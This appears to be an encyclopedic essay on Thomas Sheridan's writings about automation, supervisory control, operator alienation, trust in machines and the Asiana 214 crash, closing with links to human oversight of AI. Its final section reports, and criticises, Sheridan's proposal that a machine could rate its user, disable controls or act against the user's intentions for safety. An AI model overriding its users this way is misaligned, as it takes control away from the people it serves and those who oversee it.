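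The cases support the point about design better than they support any claim about how common such failures are. Sheridan and Nadler took most of them from accident reports and popular books about bad design, where one would expect to find design errors. They had no comparison group of flights in which the automation worked, or in which it failed and the crew coped. They also assigned the causes by their own judgment. The review is therefore a useful checklist for designers, but it cannot show whether automation makes flying more or less safe overall.

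### Air traffic control and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, so it had the most reason of any agency to read the review, but it was not a sponsor. Sheridan's Volpe biographies mention aviation projects but no FAA post. MIT Human Systems Laboratory's *Sheridan, T.B* also lists a 1995 study of pilots' performance and workload with simulated GPS displays, without naming a sponsor. None of this is evidence that he shaped FAA policy.

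Sheridan and Nadler were cautious about automating air traffic control but did not oppose it. Their main evidence was a 2001 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, who gave controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. The tool was highly reliable and helped controllers report conflicts sooner, but in one scenario it missed a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. Controllers then noticed the conflict very late or not at all, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they worked the same scenario without the tool.

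This result is difficult for designers because the controllers were not being careless. Checking a tool that is nearly always right takes time from other work and rarely finds an error. Sheridan and Nadler suggested that controllers might choose among several levels of automation, as airline pilots already do, and recommended moving back toward manual control when the automation cannot handle a situation. But the controllers in the experiment did not know they were in such a situation, so a choice of levels would not have helped them.

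In the review, Sheridan and Nadler also criticized how air traffic control handled mistakes. They described a "blame game", made worse by decades of conflict between labor and management, in which controllers were reluctant to report their own errors or their colleagues'. They wanted managers to accept that errors will happen and encourage staff to report them and suggest improvements. They pointed to Japanese manufacturing, where W. Edwards Deming had taught companies to discuss errors openly, and to similar efforts in American medicine. The argument is sensible, since faults can't be fixed if they aren't reported, but they gave no figures on how many errors controllers failed to report.

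## Views on alienation, trust and responsibility

Sheridan had been warning for 25 years about automation's effects on the people who supervise it when he and Nadler reviewed its failures. He published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in October 1980, and looked back on its argument in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers. In his view, people often do not quite trust an automated system because they do not understand how it works or why it does what it does. They also sometimes expect it to know more than it does, which gets them into trouble when conditions are unusual.

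Ignorance of how a machine works can cause both distrust and excessive trust. Without that knowledge, a person has no good way to judge when to rely on the machine, and may rely on it too little or too much at different times.

### Forms of alienation

Sheridan used "alienation" for the ways automation separates people from their work, skills, understanding and sense of responsibility. His longest list of these, in his 1991 HFES presidential address, *Automation*, has twelve entries and no definitions. In *The Human Face of Technology*, a 2005 collection of such addresses, Hancock calls the text Sheridan's notes, which probably explains why it is so brief.

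The first six rows of the table are based on Sheridan's earlier explanations of those forms in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*. The other six rows give the ordinary meanings of his terms.

| Form of alienation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Separation from the task | The operator no longer has hands-on contact with the product |
| Deskilling | The operator does a different job from before and may lose old skills, and an identity with them |
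| Mystification and misplaced trust | The operator does not know what the machine will do next, and may rely on it for things it cannot do |
| Intimidation by the computer's power | The operator depends on the machine and so feels inferior to it |
| Sense of enslavement | The operator feels that the machine is in charge |
| Diffusion and abandonment of responsibility | The operator stops taking responsibility for what the machine does |
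| Unemployment | The worker loses a job or fears losing it |
| Erratic mental workload | Long quiet periods alternate with bursts of intense work |
| Centralized control | Managers gain control over the work and workers lose it |
| Desocialization | The worker has less contact with other people |
| Technological illiteracy | The user lacks the knowledge to use the technology well |
| Sense of not being productive | The user no longer feels responsible for what gets done |

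The list mixes working conditions with feelings, and the two do not matter equally for safety. An operator who feels inferior to a machine may still supervise it well, but even a contented operator cannot do so without knowing what the machine will do next.

Sheridan gave no figures on how common any of this was, so neither the essay nor the address resolves the NASA study group's doubt that alienation was growing. As remedies, he proposed education and giving workers a say in whether to introduce a machine and how to use it. He thought hiring more skilled and better-educated people might also help, but could be unworkable for economic, legal or ethical reasons.

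Some indirect evidence suggests that distance weakens people's sense of responsibility. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, 2004 lecture slides from a course on human supervisory control, cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. According to the slides, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 percent refused when the person was out of sight. However, Milgram's volunteers were obeying an experimenter rather than supervising a machine.

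### Trust and trustworthiness

In the 1991 address Sheridan also listed seven conditions for trust in a machine. He had first proposed them in 1988, in a paper on military command and control. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defined them roughly as follows:

- **Reliability:** the machine makes few errors.
- **Robustness:** it can handle variations of its task.
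- **Familiarity:** the user has experience with it.
- **Understandability:** the user can see how and why it is doing what it does.
- **Explication of intention:** it tells the user what it will do next.
- **Usefulness:** it does what is most important to the user.
- **Dependence:** the user relies on it rather than on other ways of doing the job.

Familiarity and dependence describe the user, and the other five describe the machine. Sheridan used this difference to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to use a machine despite being vulnerable to it and unable to predict it fully. Trustworthiness is how much the machine deserves that trust, and he thought engineers could measure much of it objectively.

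People's trust in a machine may not match its trustworthiness, because familiarity and dependence can grow while the machine stays the same. A driver who has used a lane-keeping system for a year without trouble may trust it more, even though it is no better at finding the lane in snow. Users may also switch off a new system with an excellent test record because they don't know it yet. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

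Sheridan did not rank the conditions, because he thought their importance depended entirely on the context. When a nuclear reactor has to shut down, a mechanism drops control rods into it at once, without an operator. Reliability is almost all that matters there. But a buyer might return a coffee maker because the instructions make no sense. He presented no data, but suggested asking the expected users of a particular system, such as airline pilots or anesthesiologists, to rank the conditions and then measuring how much they disagree.

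### Four dilemmas

The journal *Studi organizzativi* reprinted *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* in 2020, but the essay is much older. Its history of the field stops at 1985, but it mentions the shooting down of a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf, which happened in July 1988, so this version dates from the late 1980s.

In the essay, Sheridan argued that telerobots had made four old dilemmas more pressing: determinism versus free will, reliability versus creativity, new technology versus the prevention of alienation, and objectivity versus advocacy.

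The dilemma of determinism and free will is about who decides what is good. Analysts had always taken a human-machine system's goal, such as keeping a gun on its target, as given and measured the operator's performance against it. Once a computer does the steering, the operator's main job is to choose the goal, so analysts no longer have a fixed standard for measuring performance.

Economists offered a possible solution in utility, a number that puts different kinds of benefit on one scale. A computer that advises a ship's captain on routes, for example, needs a figure for how much fuel is worth burning to save an hour. But Sheridan noted that psychologists had cast doubt on classical utility theory as a way to make such trade-offs. He also thought it was difficult or impossible to get supervisors to state their criteria exactly, so a designer has to program a standard that the supervisor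 may be unable to specify. By 1991 he was more hopeful, and mentioned promising computer techniques for measuring what individuals value.

Sheridan discussed how to treat human error when people want both reliability and creativity. People blamed human error for Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the chemical accident at Bhopal. The public expected doctors, engineers and managers to make no mistakes, and lawsuits against professionals in the United States were at a record high. But people were also calling for more creativity, which requires trial and error. Trial and error is safest in a laboratory, but operators often meet new problems mid-shift and have to experiment on the real plant.

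Some engineers wanted to analyze people with the same failure probabilities they used for machine parts, and to eliminate every error. Sheridan leaned towards those who wanted to tolerate some variation. He wrote that many analysts of industrial accidents had concluded that operators with more freedom to make small errors would have found the problem in time to prevent the large error. He named none of these analysts, so the claim is hard to check.

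The conflict is also less general than he made it sound. Trial and error is safe when the operator can see the effect of a small mistake and undo it, which may be possible in a plant that changes over hours but not in an aircraft about to land. The decision aids he described elsewhere in the essay would also ease the conflict, since they let an operator try an action in simulation first.

The dilemma of technology and alienation is how people can stay responsible for work they no longer do by hand. Telerobots keep people out of dangerous places and extend their strength and reach, so refusing to use them has drawbacks too. Within the International Federation of Automatic Control, one group favored objectivity and modeled the worker mathematically as another part of the system, while another favored advocacy and campaigned for better working lives. Sheridan reported that the groups agreed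 both views were essential but found them very hard to combine.

### The argument about responsibility

Taken together, these writings contain an argument with four premises:

1. Supervisors need to understand what the machine is doing and what it will do next.
2. Extra modes, and distance from the work, make this harder.
3. Supervisors who do not understand the machine trust it too much or too little.
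4. When something goes wrong, other people still hold the supervisor responsible.

In 1991 Sheridan divided the job of supervising a machine into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A supervisor can't diagnose a problem without some idea of what the machine should be doing.

Modes are settings that change how the automation behaves, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode may misread what the aircraft does next. Each new mode gives the pilot more to remember, and some modes are rarely needed.

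The premise about trust has independent support. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that overreliance can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They also found that people differ so much that their use of automation is difficult to predict. The premise therefore describes a tendency that many operators will not fit.

Bainbridge (1983) had already described how the fourth premise comes about in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers commonly automate normal operation and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which can increase the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Sheridan added that responsibility is clearest when hardware breaks, because the fault is usually detectable and people can blame the equipment or its maker. More often the cause is a mixture of unusual weather or traffic, software not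 designed for the situation, and a slight misunderstanding by the crew.

### Asiana 214

Sheridan's main example in 2014 was Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. According to the accident report he quoted, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic throttle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed.

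None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. The aircraft sank too low and then slowed. At 100 feet the crew tried too late to abandon the landing, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall.

The first two premises fit well. The pilot twice did something that would have been reasonable if the aircraft had been in a different mode, and nobody on board realized what the throttle had stopped doing. Years earlier, the crew of the Airbus A300 in the Volpe review had lost their automatic throttle in a similar way, so designers had some warning.

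The evidence for misplaced trust is more mixed. The investigators named reliance on automation as a factor, but they also named expectancy, workload and fatigue. A tired crew can miss a falling airspeed even in a simple aircraft. Distance was not a factor, since the pilots were at the controls. Sheridan did not discuss who took the blame, so his account offers no evidence for or against the fourth premise.

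### Objections and emergencies

Sheridan agreed that training in throttle modes and closer attention to standard procedures were one answer to problems with automation. He mostly advised pilots and controllers to learn the automation's logic and limits, keep track of its mode, and know how long it takes to regain manual control. He also told them to complain if the documentation was inadequate.

He doubted whether busy people could use such knowledge when they needed it. Some people take much longer than average to grasp a situation and act, especially under stress, and a system with enough modes may be too complex for any of them. This is plausible, but he did not compare well-trained crews with crews flying simpler automation, so he had no evidence on how much training could achieve.

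A harder objection to answer is that keeping people involved reduces safety when the machine does the job better. Sheridan's own example of the reactor shutdown supports this objection, because waiting for an operator to approve inserting the control rods would make the plant more dangerous.

Sheridan discussed the problem as a choice between adaptive and adaptable automation. Adaptive automation changes how it works when something it measures changes, such as speed, altitude or traffic, while adaptable automation changes only when a person changes it. He wrote in 2014 that aviation used almost entirely the adaptable kind, although computer specialists kept pressing for the adaptive kind. He was wary of this because research had linked taking people out of decisions to complacency, over-reliance and a poorer grasp of the situation.

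But he made an exception for emergencies. He thought that if a person failed to do something required within a well-defined time, the automation "had better take control", at least to "buy time" for the person to recover. This exception is narrow, because designers have to define the emergency in advance and decide how long the automation should wait. For it to step in when the operator is overloaded, they also need a quick and reliable measure of workload, which he did not think they had.

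Sheridan also did not think an off switch solved the problem. People need time, often more than designers expect, to work out what has gone wrong before they can fly or direct traffic by hand. He therefore called on developers to adopt a policy with "clear guidelines allocating authority and responsibility". He did not draft one, but his examples suggest that a fair policy would not hold people responsible for events they had no time to prevent.

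Writers on AI have had similar trouble with the terms "oversight" and "control". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes earlier work for failing to define the two terms or distinguish between them. The distinction matters for responsibility because someone who only oversees a system may be unable to stop it in time.

### Wiener, AI and the last human role

Sheridan took his image of a dangerous machine from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener compared the computer to the golem of Jewish legend. Sheridan said that a computer does what its programmers told it to do, which may not be what its users want or expect. The Asiana autopilot was dangerous in this way when it made the aircraft climb towards the altitude in its settings.

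Sheridan warned about poor supervision and misplaced trust. None of these texts contains a warning that machines will take over from humanity. In his lists, "enslavement" is a feeling an operator may have. When he asked how long automation should wait before "seizing control", he meant a handover that designers had programmed for an emergency.

In a 1991 address, Sheridan predicted that automation would never replace people. He probably meant that some people would always be needed as supervisors. He cannot have meant that nobody would lose a job to a machine, because he listed "actual unemployment" as a form of alienation in the same address. Parsons and Kearsley (1981) had made a similar but more cautious claim in *Human Factors and Robotics*, where they saw "little possibility that people will be entirely excluded" from work with robots. By 2016 Sheridan was treating the effect on jobs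 as an open question. According to *Robots may be able to lift, drive, and chat* (2016), an HFES news release, he asked his colleagues to consider how robots might provide jobs rather than take them away.

AI agents now write software and carry out long tasks with nobody approving each step, so they have replaced human work that looked secure in 1991. People still set most of their goals and try to supervise them. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) treats supervisory control as one of two main approaches to controlling AI, the other being teams of people and machines. So far this is consistent with the narrow reading. But people may be supervising AI because they want to keep control, even where the machine could do the task without them, so their supervision gives little support to "never".

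Sheridan was more tentative about values. In the late 1980s he wrote that AI researchers were already encroaching on planning, and that deciding what is good was perhaps the last human role. "No one that I know asserts that a computer can do that!" he added. He was reporting his colleagues' opinions rather than making an argument, and the remark is now dated because current AI systems readily produce judgments about what is good. The better reason to keep the role human is that people have to live with the results, so they have a claim to decide even if a computer could judge as well.

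In a 2019 paper on trust, Sheridan proposed judging intelligent automation on six scales, including care, fairness and loyalty, that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had developed for human morality. He also suggested that a computer could keep a record of how far to trust its user. For example, if a driver kept letting the fuel run low, the car could turn on its warning light earlier. In some cases the computer might disable controls to prevent damage or waste.

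These proposals conflict somewhat with his earlier warnings. A machine that disables a control because it rates its user as unreliable could easily add to the loss of control and mystification he listed in 1991. He left open whether such a machine should explain its reasons, though he noted that users prefer to know them. He also admitted that understanding how deep learning systems reach their decisions was "essentially not even possible", so these systems fail one of his seven conditions for trust.

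Most of the 2019 scales measure how well the machine serves its user's aims. But Sheridan allowed the machine to act against the user's apparent intentions when the user's safety was at significant risk, as long as it explained why. In practice, the designer rather than the user would often decide how much risk is significant.
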